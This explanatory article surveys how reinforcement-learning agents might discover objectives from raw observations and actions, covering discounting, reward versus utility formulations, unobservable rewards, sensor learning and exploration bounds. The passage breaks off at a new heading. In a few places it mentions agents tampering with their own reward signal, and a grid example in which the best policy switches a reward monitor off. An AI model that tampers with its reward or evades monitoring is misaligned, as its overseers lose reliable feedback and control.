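# How agents can learn objectives from raw observations and their own actions, without curated data

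## An agent that has only observations and actions

In unsupervised objective discovery, an agent learns what to aim for from its own observations and actions, without demonstrations, labels or a stated goal. An agent is any system that takes in information from its surroundings and acts on them, such as a robot, a program that plays a video game or a language model that operates a computer. Its objective is whatever its choices optimise, which may be a numerical score, a particular state of affairs or a ranking of possible outcomes. The subject belongs mostly to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from the results of their actions. It also draws on decision theory and on an old philosophical dispute over whether reason can choose ends or only means.

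People usually supply the objective. Levine (2021) points out in *Understanding the World Through Action* that reinforcement learning algorithms need a user to specify the task goal by hand, and that human effort, including curating and labelling datasets, is often the main obstacle to training on more data. An agent that found its own objective would avoid some of that work. How far an agent can do this depends on its evidence and on what its designers built into it before it observed anything.

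### The loop between agent and environment

In the standard model, the agent takes an action, the environment (everything outside the agent) responds, the agent's sensors deliver an observation, and the agent acts again. The sequence of observations and actions so far is the agent's history, which is the only evidence an agent has without outside help. A policy is a rule that, for each history, gives the agent's next action or a probability for each possible action. In *AIXIJS*, a thesis that implements general-purpose learning agents in small simulated worlds, Aslanides (2016) stresses that, unlike in ordinary machine learning, the data depend on what the agent does, so its policy affects what it can learn.

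*A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2006) illustrates its framework with four observations, each paired with a reward, a number that scores the step. Cold scores 0, warm 1, hot 0.3 and roasting 0. Suppose the agent can "heat", which raises the room's temperature by one level, up to roasting, or "hold", which leaves it unchanged. An agent that heats when the room is cold and holds otherwise will have the history cold, heat, warm, hold, warm, hold, and so on.

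The state of an environment is everything about it that affects what happens next. The agent may not see all of it, a condition called partial observability. Suppose the heater is broken in half of such rooms. Whether the heater works is part of the state, but the thermometer reads "cold" at the start in either case. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) describes the two usual models. In a Markov decision process, the agent sees the state directly, and the state contains all the information needed to predict the next state and reward. In a partially observable Markov decision process, the agent receives only an observation. Memory can partly compensate for this. An agent that remembers pressing "heat" and still reads "cold" can conclude that the heater is broken, even though its latest observation is identical to its first.

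To compare policies the agent needs one number for each. The usual choice is the expected discounted return, which Legg and Hutter write as

V = (1/Γ) · E[γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …]

Here r₁, r₂, … are the rewards at successive steps, γ is a discount between 0 and 1 that shrinks the weight of later rewards, Γ is the sum of the weights, and E is the average over all chance outcomes. With γ = ½, the weights are ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, and Γ is 1. In a room with a working heater, an agent that stops at warm collects 0, 1, 1, 1 and so on, for a value of 0.5. An agent that never stops heating passes through warm and hot to roasting. It collects 0, 1, 0.3 and then nothing, for a value of 0.25 + 0.0375 = 0.2875. In a room with a broken heater, both agents collect nothing, so their expected values across the two kinds of room are half as large, 0.25 and about 0.144.

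### Goal, reward signal and strategy

That calculation used known scores. An agent in the room may not know the goal (a warm room), the reward signal (which of its sensor readings, if any, is the score) or the strategy (heat while the room is cold, then hold). It may also know one of these without knowing another. For example, it may receive a reward of 1 without knowing that warmth caused it, or know that the room should be warm without knowing how to warm it.

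Programs that teach themselves board games learn strategy, but they are given the objective. AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, started from the rules of chess and improved by playing against itself. Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, uses it to distinguish instrumental values, which matter as means to something else, from final values, which matter for their own sake. Within a few hours AlphaZero had learned to value its queen above its knights, yet it would sacrifice the queen in any position where doing so won the game. It learned the queen's instrumental value from experience, but its designers had supplied winning as the final value. Aslanides's formal description of Go also includes the objective, with a reward of 0 in every position until one player has won, and then plus or minus 1. AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go from self-play, also had its win condition from the start.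 Without a scoring rule, such a program would have no basis for preferring one move to another, however long it played.

### Where an objective can come from

An environment may contain an objective even if nobody states it to the agent. A video game without instructions has a win condition in its code, and a robot may receive a score as one unlabeled reading among hundreds. The agent then has to discover the objective and can get it wrong. It has to explore widely enough to encounter the rewarding event, and then test which signal or end state behaves like a score. A world model, a learned model that predicts what the agent will observe after each possible action, helps it plan these tests.

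An agent may also learn its objective from other agents. People who cook and tidy in view of a robot are pursuing their own goals, and inverse reinforcement learning infers from their behaviour the reward that would explain it. Petersen's example is an agent that always aims to do what humans would find most rewarding, and must work out what that is from their conduct, their coaching and what they say about themselves. However, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) note in *From AGI to ASI* that third-person observations can be causally insufficient for learning to make decisions, partly because the person acting may have relied on information that the watcher never receives.

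Designers may instead build a drive into the agent by giving it an intrinsic reward, which it computes from its own experience using a rule they wrote. The rule might reward surprise, for example, or control over its surroundings. Levine's candidate objectives include learning to reach any feasible state and learning to produce as wide a range of outcomes as possible. Levine imagines a robot that spends its spare time picturing outcomes it could produce and practising producing them. A goal-conditioned policy, which takes a goal as an extra input and tries to reach it, suits this kind of practice. The agent doesn't have to infer its objective, as it would have to infer a game's win condition, so it can't infer it wrongly, but the drive may still be a poor guide to what people want.

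### Why observations do not settle an objective

Suppose the heated room gives no rewards, and the agent's sensors report only "cold", "warm", "hot" or "roasting". Two agents explore the room, gather the same history and learn the same world model. Both correctly predict that constant heating leads to roasting. One ranks outcomes by the scores given earlier, so it prefers stopping at warm (0.5) to constant heating (0.2875). The other, which might be running a kiln, scores roasting as 1 and everything else as 0, so it prefers constant heating (0.125) to stopping at warm (0). More observations would not make their preferences agree, because they already agree about every observation. The world model predicts what follows from each course of action, but the agent needs something else to rank those predictions.

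Petersen gives a more general argument, with roots in Aristotle and Hume. Learning is guided by feedback, unlike arbitrary change such as the effect of a blow to the head. Feedback measures error, which is distance from some standard. So an agent that revises a supposedly final goal in response to feedback must be comparing that goal with a further standard, which is its real final goal. At least one criterion therefore has to be in place before learning starts.

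This still leaves room for discovery. Petersen discusses philosopher Nick Bostrom's example of an agent whose fixed goal is to realise whatever values someone has described in an envelope. The agent begins with almost no idea of what this goal requires, and learns by revising its beliefs about the envelope's contents. An agent in an unfamiliar game could be in the same position if its designers gave it the criterion "reach whatever this game treats as winning". Petersen hopes to go further and blend simpler values into a complex final value that a machine can learn, though the simpler values would still need a source.

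Even when an agent can observe its reward, part of the criterion for judging its behaviour remains unspecified. Legg and Hutter describe an environment that gives a reward equal to the agent's last action, which is either 0 or 1. One agent always chooses at random and averages a half. Another chooses 0 for the first 100 steps, then 1 until step 5,000, and then chooses at random. The random agent does better at the beginning, the other does better for the next few thousand steps, and in the limit they do equally well. Which agent is better depends on how much near rewards count relative to distant ones, and the rewards don't determine that weighting. Genewein and colleagues likewise note that this trade-off has no unique optimal solution in tasks with no fixed end, so the theory requires choosing a discounting scheme.

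### Reward as a percept, or utility over histories

Legg and Hutter put the agent's criterion in the percept, the whole signal that the environment sends to the agent at each step, which in their scheme consists of an observation and a reward. They rejected fixing a goal inside the agent because that would restrict each agent to one goal. They also rejected explaining the goal in words, because the agent would have to understand language, which rules out even dogs and cats. A reward channel avoids both problems because the agent always maximises reward, and the environment can attach reward to winning a game, solving a puzzle or anything else.

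Legg and Hutter concede that this is partly a convenience. Strictly, they write, reward is "an interpretation of the state of the environment", and humans do this interpreting internally, as when touching something hot causes pain. The most accurate model would have a separate goal system that reads the environment and issues rewards. They make that system part of the environment instead, after noting that an agent with complete control over its rewards could give itself the maximum. This matters a lot for an agent that has only observations, because it can get camera images without anything evaluating the environment, but not rewards.

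AIXI, a theoretical agent due to Hutter that no computer can run exactly, has to discover its task even though it receives rewards. As Genewein and colleagues describe it, AIXI treats every computable combination of dynamics and reward function as a hypothesis, updates the probability of each as percepts arrive, and plans with the weighted mixture. Each reward gives it partial information about the rule that generates the rewards, which defines its task. However, its design already specifies which part of its input is the reward.

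The alternative is to drop the reward channel and score outcomes directly. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) generalises AIXI in this way. The environment produces only observations, and a utility function assigns a number to each possible history. Some utility functions have no best policy. In one example, the agent earns 1 − 1/t if it first presses a button at step t, with no discounting. The agent should press eventually, but it would always earn more by waiting one more step. Wyeth and Hutter exclude such cases by requiring the utility function to be continuous, which means roughly that events far enough in the future make little difference to the total.

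A utility function of this kind must also assign values to histories that end. Wyeth and Hutter describe a "perilous" environment in which a safe action gives a reward of 1, while a risky action has an even chance of giving a reward of 2 or ending the interaction. If rewards at successive steps are weighted by ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, always playing safe is worth 1, and always taking the risk is worth two-thirds if nothing follows the end. But the end may mean only that the agent's model makes no further predictions. If the agent treats the end as ignorance about what follows and assumes the lowest reward the environment allows, which is 1 per step, always taking the risk is worth four-thirds, more than playing safe. The agent cannot determine by observation which interpretation is right, because it observes nothing after the end.

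Earlier proposals for utility functions came from a practical worry that an agent built to maximise a reward signal may tamper with the signal. Petersen describes a design that Bostrom adapted from a 2011 proposal by Daniel Dewey. The agent considers many candidate utility functions, assigns each a probability of being correct, and maximises their weighted average. In the heated room, an agent that is 80% confident in the living-room scores and 20% confident in the kiln scores would assign a value of 0.4 to stopping at warm and 0.255 to constant heating, so it would stop at warm. It would switch to constant heating once its confidence in the kiln scores passed about 63%. To update its confidence, the agent needs a rule for what makes a utility function correct. Bostrom calls this rule the value criterion, and the designers have to supply it.

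*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) proposes that the agent first infer a model of the environment from its interactions and then compute utility from that model. An agent with a utility function over raw histories might give a high score to the reading "warm", even if a lit match under the thermometer produced it. A utility function over the model can instead score the temperature of the room itself. However, the designers must specify what they value before the model exists, in terms that the agent can later match to some structure in the model it learns. They therefore assume that the environment contains something that fits their specification.

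The choice of format also limits which objectives an agent can have. According to the reward hypothesis, maximising the expected sum of a single number captures everything people mean by goals and purposes. Abel and colleagues report that, for this to hold with rewards that depend only on the current state and action, preferences must satisfy five axioms, one of which requires a definite ranking of every pair of outcomes. Someone who thinks happiness and justice cannot be put on one scale has preferences that break this axiom, and some attitudes to risk break another. An agent that searches for a single hidden reward behind such preferences will at best find an approximation.

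### What an unaided agent starts with

"Unaided" is therefore a relative term. An agent without curated data still has an architecture, a learning rule, prior assumptions about the world and, in many cases, a drive. AIXI is close to the theoretical agent with the fewest assumptions, and Genewein and colleagues list its core ones: the environment is computable, simpler environments are more probable in advance, and someone has specified a time horizon or a discounting scheme. A working program needs more than this. In Aslanides's software, the agent needs the number of available actions and the smallest and largest possible rewards before the interaction can begin.

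An agent's prior assumptions can change its behaviour a great deal. Aslanides gave agents the same reward to maximise in the same maze, a ten-by-ten grid with a single dispenser that gave a reward with probability 0.75. One agent's model had exactly one dispenser in an unknown place. Another agent's model treated each tile separately, so finding a dispenser on one tile had no bearing on the rest. This second agent kept exploring after it had found the only dispenser, and received a lower average reward than the first.

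A prior can also prevent an agent from ever learning the truth. Under Bayes' rule, the standard way to update probabilities on evidence, a hypothesis that starts with probability zero stays at zero whatever the agent observes. This applies to hypotheses about goals as well as mazes, so an agent that considers only goals of the form "reach a certain place" will never conclude that the goal was to avoid being seen.

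Learning without labels also depends on human design. Levine notes that common training objectives for unlabelled data, such as predicting the next word or judging whether two altered images came from the same original, take considerable human insight to devise.

### Curated data and its grey cases

Data are curated if people selected or produced them to teach the agent, as with demonstrations, labels, preferences and task descriptions. Raw video from a robot's camera is uncurated, but it becomes curated once someone cuts it down to the successful grasps. A robot that happens to see a person making tea gets only observations, unless the person is making it slowly for the robot's benefit, which makes it a demonstration. A reward function that a programmer writes is not data, but it also specifies an objective, so an agent that receives one has no objective left to discover.

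Some cases fall in between, such as Levine's proposal that a robot could learn to reach new outcomes by reusing records of quite different tasks its users had set. The users' requests determined what the robot did, and so what the records contain, but nobody chose the records to teach the new outcomes.

It is harder to say whether a model pretrained on human text, the usual starting point for agents today, has only observations and actions. Its developers trained it to predict text from the internet, mostly without labelling anything for the task it now faces. Genewein and colleagues suggest that such text implies a very broad range of tasks, and that pretraining on it can be seen as a limited approximation to the universal predictor inside AIXI. This pretraining gives the model a rich prior about goals. People have written walkthroughs, rulebooks and reviews of thousands of games, and a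 model trained on them can start a new game expecting that keys open doors and that a rising counter is probably good. Nobody selected that text to teach the new game, so it is not curated data for that game, but it is still a record of what people aim for, which an agent starting from random weights lacks. A pretrained model that works out the point of an unfamiliar game therefore does so without instructions for that game, but with much more information than its own observations and actions provide.

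## What the agent must be able to sense

An agent can learn an objective only if the objective affects something the agent observes. Suppose a room has two buttons, left and right, which make the same click. In world A, the left button earns a reward of 1 and the right button earns 0. In world B, the rewards are swapped. The agent hears the clicks but never sees a reward. If it presses left a fraction p of the time, it earns an average of p per press in world A and 1 − p in world B. These add up to 1, so the agent cannot earn more than a half in both worlds.

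### Worlds that no agent can tell apart

The same limit applies to any two worlds that produce identical observations under every policy but have opposite rewards. Let P(h) be the probability that a given policy leads to history h. To get P(h), multiply the probabilities that the policy gives to each action in h by the probabilities that the world gives to each observation. The policy responds only to the history, so its factors are the same in both worlds. The observation factors are the same by assumption, so P(h) is the same too. Now let R(h), a number between 0 and 1, be the total reward that world A attaches to h, while world B attaches 1 − R(h). The policy's expected values are

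V_A = Σ P(h)·R(h)

V_B = Σ P(h)·(1 − R(h)) = 1 − V_A

The smaller of the two is therefore at most a half. A better learning method would not help, because a learning method turns histories into actions, so it is also a policy. An agent that starts out 90% confident that it is in world A expects 0.9 per press if it always presses left, but that confidence is part of its design and no observation supports it.

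More data would not change the agent's confidence either. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds between two worlds by the ratio of the history's probability in one world to its probability in the other, and here that ratio is always 1. Murjani and Patel (2026) proved in *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes* that the odds stay at their starting value for any amount of data, and they checked the proof in Lean, a language for computer-verified proofs. Their theorem also covers worlds that differ only in ways the agent's current policy never reveals.

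One example is a maze in which the agent can wait or run. Waiting shows "left" or "right" at random. In one model of the maze, running repeats that cue, and in the other it shows a new random cue. An agent that always waits can pass through every state of the first model (no cue yet, left cue, right cue) without learning which model is true. Running could settle it. If waiting shows "left" and running then shows "right", the first model must be wrong, because it gives that sequence a probability of zero, while the second gives it a quarter.

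It is hard to tell from inside such a run whether the agent is learning slowly or not at all. Murjani and Patel wrote a program that takes two candidate models and a policy, and searches the pairs of states the models can reach together for one where their predictions differ. It reports either that no data from this policy could distinguish the models, or which action would distinguish them. Its answers matched an exhaustive check on all 3,700 pairs they tried. Earlier guarantees for learning from recorded data assume that the data can distinguish the models. This assumption failed in three of their four test environments, and adding the experiment the program identified made it hold each time. However, someone has to supply the two candidates, and the problem remains open for a whole class of models that are not listed individually.

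### Noisy sensors

Many sensors carry some information but make mistakes. Suppose the room also has a lamp that flashes on the side of the paying button with probability ½ + d, independently each time. The agent watches n flashes and goes with the majority. The majority can be wrong only if the share of correct flashes is at least d below its expected value. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its mean, limits the probability of this:

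P(majority wrong) ≤ exp(−2nd²)

To bring the bound down to 5%, the agent needs at least ln(20)/(2d²) flashes, or about 1.5/d². That is 24 flashes at d = 0.25, 600 at d = 0.05 and about 60,000 at d = 0.005. At d = 0 no number is enough, as with the two identical clicks. The bound is cautious, since 9 flashes are enough at d = 0.25 and about 270 at d = 0.05, but the required number still grows roughly as 1/d². The calculation assumes independent errors. If a dirty lens spoils every reading in the same way, more readings will not help.

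In longer tasks the hidden state changes as the agent acts, so the agent cannot simply repeat a reading. *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?* (Liu, Chung and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the worst case with a combination lock. At each step one action keeps the lock in a good state, and any other action puts it in a bad state for the rest of the episode. Both states look the same until the end, when only the good one gives a reward. With four actions and ten steps, there are 4¹⁰ (about a million) sequences, which the agent has to try blindly.

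Liu and colleagues exclude such cases with a "weakly revealing" condition. It requires the table of probabilities that each hidden state gives to each observation to have a smallest singular value of at least α, for some positive α. The smallest singular value is zero exactly when two non-overlapping mixtures of hidden states give the same observation probabilities. For the lamp, which has two states and two readings, it is 2d, so a lamp that is right 55% of the time has α = 0.1.

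Under this condition, they prove that an agent can find a nearly optimal policy in a number of episodes that grows only polynomially with the numbers of states, actions, observations and steps, and with 1/α. Their algorithm keeps every model that fits the data almost as well as the best one, and follows the best policy for the most favourable of these. They also prove that some dependence on 1/α is unavoidable. The guarantee limits how much data the agent needs, but the computing time can still be enormous. The result also assumes that the agent can already calculate the reward from each observation, so it does not show that an agent can discover a goal through imperfect sensors.

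### Memory as part of sensing

If there are more hidden states than possible readings, one reading cannot distinguish every mixture of states, however accurate the sensor. A sequence of readings may do so. Liu and colleagues extend their condition to m consecutive steps, so that what the agent sees over those steps carries information about the state it started from. With A possible actions, the number of samples in their guarantee grows with Aᵐ, and they give problems in which any algorithm needs on the order of Aᵐ⁻¹ samples.

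An agent can use such sequences only if it retains them. Suppose that Murjani and Patel's maze works as in the first model, and the agent earns 1 for correctly predicting what running will show. An agent that remembers the first cue is always right, but one that keeps only its latest reading is right half the time if it has waited several times since that cue. The second agent has the same sensors but cannot tell apart two situations that need different answers. One bit of memory is enough here, though the agent has to know which bit to keep. Memory also affects how AI systems score in unfamiliar games.

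### Learning what unlabelled sensors and motors do

So far the agent has known what its readings stand for. Pierce and Kuipers (1997) removed that knowledge in *Map Learning with Uninterpreted Sensors and Effectors*. Their learning program controlled a simulated robot in a 6-by-4-metre room with obstacles. The program received 29 numbers and could send two, without being told what any of them meant. Twenty-four of the inputs came from a ring of distance sensors, one of which was broken, and the other five were the battery voltage and a four-part compass. The outputs set the speeds of the robot's right and left treads.

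For five minutes, the program chose random motor signals and held each for a second. It then measured, for every pair of sensors, how far apart their values were on average at the same moment and how much their overall distributions of values differed. Neighbouring distance sensors usually face the same wall, so they give similar readings. The program linked two sensors if, on both measures, the difference between them was less than twice the difference between each sensor and the one most similar to it. Sensors on opposite sides of the ring had little in common, but chains of neighbours connected them, so all 23 working distance sensors ended up in one group. The other six inputs stayed separate.

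Next the program worked out how the sensors in this group were arranged. It used a statistical method called metric scaling to look for positions where the distance between two sensors matched the average difference in their readings. Two dimensions accounted for most of the variation. The resulting map was a ring with a gap where the broken sensor should have been.

With this map, the program could interpret a pattern passing from one sensor to the next as movement relative to the robot. It tried 32 combinations of motor signals for 20 minutes and averaged the pattern of movement that each produced. It then used principal component analysis, which finds the few basic patterns that combine to give all the rest. The two strongest were turning and driving forward. The program found motor signals that produced each, which converted two tread speeds into one control for turning and another for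 driving forward.

Finally, the program built new quantities from the raw readings, such as the smallest distance in the ring, and tested whether its actions changed them predictably. It discarded the battery voltage and the broken sensor because they hardly changed. A quantity that passed the test could serve as a target to reach or to hold constant. For example, a robot follows a wall by keeping its distance from the wall constant as it moves. The program could build a map of places and paths from such behaviours.

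The method assumed that sensor readings changed smoothly as the robot moved, that the sensors had no noise, and that nothing moved except the robot. Pierce and Kuipers also supplied the statistical tools and the rules for building new quantities. The same grouping and layout steps recovered the grid of a simulated camera, so they were not specific to distance sensors. Even so, *Learning from Uninterpreted Experience in the SSH*, by Kuipers, Beeson and colleagues, later described the 1997 work as solving "a very restricted version" of the problem.

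Pierce and Kuipers relied on neighbouring sensors giving similar readings. In *Is There Something Out There?*, Philipona, O'Regan and Nadal (2003) dropped this assumption and showed how an organism with arbitrary wiring could work out the dimension of the space around it. When an agent moves a metre to the left, its sensors change just as they would if everything else moved a metre to the right. Closing an eyelid has no such equivalent in the outside world, and the agent cannot move in a way that reproduces the effect of one lamp moving while the others stay still. The changes that can come from movement of either the agent or its surroundings are shifts and turns of the agent as a whole relative to those surroundings. Three-dimensional space allows six independent shifts and turns, along three directions and around three axes, while a flat world would allow three.

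In a follow-up, Philipona, O'Regan and colleagues, in *Perception of the structure of the physical world*, applied this to a simulated rat's head with two eyes, two ears and eight whiskers. They scrambled its signals into 300 inputs and 300 outputs. The program proceeded in three steps:

1. It moved the body while the surroundings stayed still. The inputs varied in 14 independent ways. The head had 16 controls, but in each eye the pupil and eyelids both merely altered the amount of light.
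2. It held the body still while the surroundings moved. The inputs varied in 27 ways, three for each of nine lights.
3. It combined the two sets of changes. If they had nothing in common, together they would have 41 dimensions. They had 35, so they shared 14 + 27 − 35 = 6.

The program could then find motor commands that moved the head as a rigid whole. The method needs sensors that can register any change in the surroundings while the body is still. The simulation also made the task easier by providing separate periods in which only the body or only the surroundings moved.

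Either program would let an agent express a goal, such as keeping a certain distance or reaching a place. Neither program ranks these goals, and an agent that receives a feedback signal without knowing what it means would still have to work out which readings are good.

### Rewards that the agent sees only sometimes

A reward can exist even when the agent can't see it. If the supervisor who scores a robot's work goes home, the robot stops getting scores, but its task stays the same. In *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025) study a model of this situation that Parisi's group introduced in 2024. The model combines two processes, the environment and the monitor. The environment changes state as usual and generates a reward at every step. The monitor, which might be a person or an instrument, has its own states that determine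 whether the agent sees that reward.

At each step the agent sees the states of both processes and chooses an action for each. It then receives either the true reward or the symbol ⊥, which means it did not see the reward. The monitor may also impose a penalty, which the agent always sees. The agent must maximise the expected discounted sum of all rewards, seen or unseen, minus penalties. A reward of 0 is a known score, as in a game that scores nothing until the last move, whereas ⊥ leaves the reward unknown.

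In one test world, a small grid, treasure is worth 1, gold bars 0.1 and a snake −10. A button turns a monitor on and off. The agent can see its rewards only while the monitor is on, and it loses 0.2 per step during that time. Once it knows where the treasure is, the best policy is to switch the monitor off and go there, but it has to turn the monitor on first to find the treasure. Optimism, a common approach to exploration, means trying whatever might turn out to be best. It fails here because the agent can already see that pressing the button only reduces its reward. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) points out that, in a similar example, the agent has to take this suboptimal action even if many other rewards are visible.

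*Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020; first presented at a workshop in 2016) examines the simpler case in which the agent can see any reward immediately by giving up a fixed amount of reward, c. In the two-button example, suppose worlds A and B are equally likely and the agent has n presses. An agent that never looks expects to earn n/2. An agent that looks at its first reward expects ½ from that press, then knows which button gives reward and earns n − 1 from the rest, for a total of n − ½ − c. Looking is therefore worthwhile if c is less than (n − 1)/2, which is 5 when there are 11 presses.

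With noisy rewards the decision is harder, because one more reading seldom changes which button looks best. An agent that values only its next reading may conclude that looking is worthless and stop too soon. Krueger and colleagues measure the loss by regret, the expected shortfall against always choosing the best option and never paying:

Regret = E[Σ (μ* − Rₜ + c·Qₜ)]

Here μ* is the average reward of the best option, Rₜ is the reward at step t, and Qₜ is 1 if the agent observes that reward and 0 otherwise. In the worst case, regret grows in proportion to n^(2/3), compared with n^(1/2) when observing rewards carries no penalty. Over a million steps, ignoring constants, regret is 10,000 rather than 1,000. One proposed rule estimates how many observations it would take to change which option the agent prefers, and makes them only if their total penalty is small compared with the expected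 loss from committing now.

When observing a reward carries a penalty, some rewards are not worth observing. In the "long-Y" environment, every route follows the same corridor before it splits into two ends. Rewards in the corridor cannot affect the agent's choice, so it should observe only the rewards at the two ends. To recognise this, it has to know the layout, which it can learn without penalty. *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) describes another environment, where the fork comes early and every reward can affect the first choice, so the agent should observe them all.

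If some rewards are never visible, the agent again cannot tell some possible worlds apart. Kazemipour and colleagues define the set of worlds that share the same states, actions, dynamics and monitor but differ in the rewards the agent can never see. No policy is best in all of them, so they aim for the policy that is best in the worst one, where every hidden reward takes its lowest possible value. Suppose one path leads to a snake, another to gold, and a third to an outcome the agent can never observe. The agent takes the gold, even if the third path leads to a treasure. The agent's observations don't support this pessimism over a more hopeful guess, so the designers had to choose it, and they also told the agent the lowest value a reward can take.

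Their algorithm alternates between episodes in which it looks for rewards it has not yet seen and episodes in which it pursues the best policy under the pessimistic assumption. The number of steps on which it falls noticeably short of that policy grows in proportion to 1/ρ, where ρ is the smallest non-zero probability of seeing a reward, and they show that this dependence is essentially unavoidable. When the grid's monitor revealed rewards only 5% of the time, the agent learned much more slowly but still found the cautious policy. It needed about 30% fewer steps if it knew in advance how the monitor worked. The algorithm beat the previous best method on 43 of 48 benchmarks and matched it on the other five.

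In larger problems, an agent has to estimate unseen rewards from similar situations, and may overgeneralize. Mohammedalamen, in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, formally defines this problem and reduces it by training agents to act cautiously where they are uncertain about the reward. But this only works if the agent can see some rewards. If the monitor hid them all, a cautious agent would assume the same lowest reward for every action and, apart from the monitor's penalties, would have no reason to prefer one policy to another.

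### Keeping only what matters for a goal

An agent cannot store everything it senses, and what it can safely discard depends on its goal. *States as goal-directed concepts* (Amir, Niv and Langdon, 2023) builds this into the definition of a state. It defines a goal as a preference ordering over probability distributions of histories, and groups histories that the agent ranks as equally good into the same "telic" state. For an agent that cares only about how often a room gets roasting hot, a morning when the room is cold is equivalent to one when it is warm. An agent that wants a comfortable living room must distinguish the two mornings, even though it has the same thermometer.

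Amir and colleagues tried this on data from rats that smelled an odour and then poked their noses into one of two wells for sugar water. The wells differed in how much they gave and how soon. The researchers described each rat's goal as a weighted sum of three preferences, for larger amounts, shorter delays and the right-hand side. The weights on amount and delay were higher for the rats than for simulated animals that chose at random, but the weight on side was not. Under such a goal, two sequences of trials with the same weighted total count as the same state, whatever the order of events.

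A running total of this kind is not always enough to choose the next action. In the maze where running repeats the first cue, an agent that has seen "left" and one that has seen "right" have earned the same so far, but should make different predictions. So the agent also has to remember whatever affects what it can earn later.

Amir and colleagues start from a goal and derive the states from it, but an agent still looking for its objective must decide what to store before it knows what matters. If it merges "cold" and "warm" to save memory, and its task turns out to be keeping the room warm, it cannot tell from its records which of its actions succeeded. Until it has some evidence about its objective, it therefore needs to keep more detail than any single goal would require.

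## How the agent must explore, and how much experience it needs

An agent can learn an objective only if it reaches the situations where the objective shows, and random action may never get it there. Suppose a lock needs 20 correct choices in a row, each between left and right. A wrong choice ends the attempt, and the agent gets a reward only if the lock opens. An agent that chooses at random succeeds with probability

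(½)²⁰ = 1/1,048,576

so it needs about a million attempts on average, and each extra step would double that number. Every failed attempt earns zero, so until the lock opens the rewards give the agent no reason to prefer one choice to another. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) uses a lock of this kind to explain why agents need a deliberate exploration strategy. *Efficient exploration with Double Uncertain Value Networks* (2017) compares a similar chain of choices to Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which players must get past many hazards before they score.

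Now suppose the agent can see how many steps it has completed and remember what it chose. It can repeat the choices that worked and learn from the ones that failed. Each step has only two choices, so if left fails at step 7, right must be correct there. Each failure therefore settles one of the 20 steps, and the lock opens by the 21st attempt. Until the lock opens, this agent receives no more reward than the random one did. Its advantage comes from observing its progress, which was impossible in Liu and colleagues' lock because the good and bad states looked the same.

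### Exploring before any reward is known

In a world with many branches, an agent that doesn't know its objective can't tell which branch will matter, so it has to prepare for all of them. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) works out how much experience this takes. In the exploration phase, the agent acts for a number of episodes of equal length and records its states and actions without receiving any reward. In the planning phase, it receives a reward function and must compute a nearly optimal policy from its records, without acting again. The records have to be good enough for every possible reward function, including one that an adversary chose after seeing them.

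Their algorithm works as follows:

1. For each state and each step of the episode, the agent invents a reward of 1 for being in that state at that step, and 0 otherwise. It uses an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm to learn policies that earn this reward, which are policies that reach the state as often as possible.
2. It alters each policy to act at random once it arrives, so that it tries every action there.
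3. It repeatedly picks one of these policies at random, runs it for an episode and records what happens.
4. It estimates the probability that an action leads from one state to another by dividing the number of times it saw that move by the number of times it took the action in that state.
5. When a reward function arrives, it plans in the estimated model. It can work backwards from the last step, choosing in each state the action with the highest expected total reward.

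Some states are so hard to reach that the agent will never collect enough data about them. Let S be the number of states, H the number of steps in an episode and ε the largest acceptable shortfall in expected total reward. At each step, Jin and colleagues ignore any state that no policy can reach with a probability of at least δ = ε/(2SH²). There are SH pairs of state and step, and reaching an ignored pair can add at most H to the total because each reward is at most 1. Ignoring these pairs therefore changes the expected total by at most SH × δ × H = ε/2.

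With A possible actions, the main term in the number of episodes the algorithm needs, leaving out constants and logarithms, is

H⁵S²A/ε²

With 10 states, two actions, five steps and an acceptable shortfall of 0.5 out of a possible 5, the formula gives 3,125 × 100 × 2 / 0.25, or 2.5 million episodes. Doubling the number of states or halving the shortfall would quadruple the number of episodes from this formula. The full bound also has a term that grows as S⁴AH⁷/ε. That term comes to about 3 billion here, and it exceeds the first unless ε is below 1/2,500. The bound is therefore a better guide to how the requirement grows than to how many episodes a real agent would need.

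Later algorithms needed fewer episodes. In *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration*, Ridel and Cohen (2026) list successive bounds whose main terms scale with H⁵, H⁴ and H³. In the example, the H⁴ bound would be 500,000 episodes and the H³ bound 100,000. They also proved that no algorithm can improve on H³S²A/ε², apart from constant and logarithmic factors, if the environment's dynamics may differ from step to step.

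If the agent knows the reward in advance, the corresponding rate is H³SA/ε² (Steier, 2026, *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*), which is 10,000 episodes in the example. Not knowing the reward thus multiplies the number of episodes needed by S. An agent preparing for one known reward needs only the average value of wherever each action leads, which is a single number, but an agent preparing for any reward needs the probability of every next state. Suppose an action has 1,000 about equally likely outcomes, and the agent slightly misjudges the probability of each. Under most rewards, its overestimates and underestimates roughly cancel. But a later reward might give 1 for exactly the outcomes it underestimated, and then the errors add up. Jin and colleagues' proof that the extra factor of S is unavoidable uses many states of this kind.

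The extra data may be worthwhile for an agent that expects many tasks, because exploring afresh for each reward would take more episodes in total once there were more than about S rewards. An agent can also avoid most of the extra factor by listing the possible rewards before it explores, which Ridel and Cohen call reward-agnostic exploration. The main term is then H³SA/ε² again, as long as the list is not too long. An agent in an unfamiliar game that considers a few hundred goals, such as reaching an exit or collecting every coin, can therefore need much less experience than one that must prepare for any possible reward. However, the guarantee does not cover the true objective if it is missing from the list.

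Jin and colleagues point out that if an agent visits every reachable state and tries every action often enough, it will also gather enough data to learn any reward the environment gives. Thorough exploration can therefore expose an agent to a hidden reward, although the agent still has to recognise it. If the environment gives no reward, the agent finishes exploring with a good model but no objective, so someone has to supply one in the planning phase.

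### Worlds too large to list

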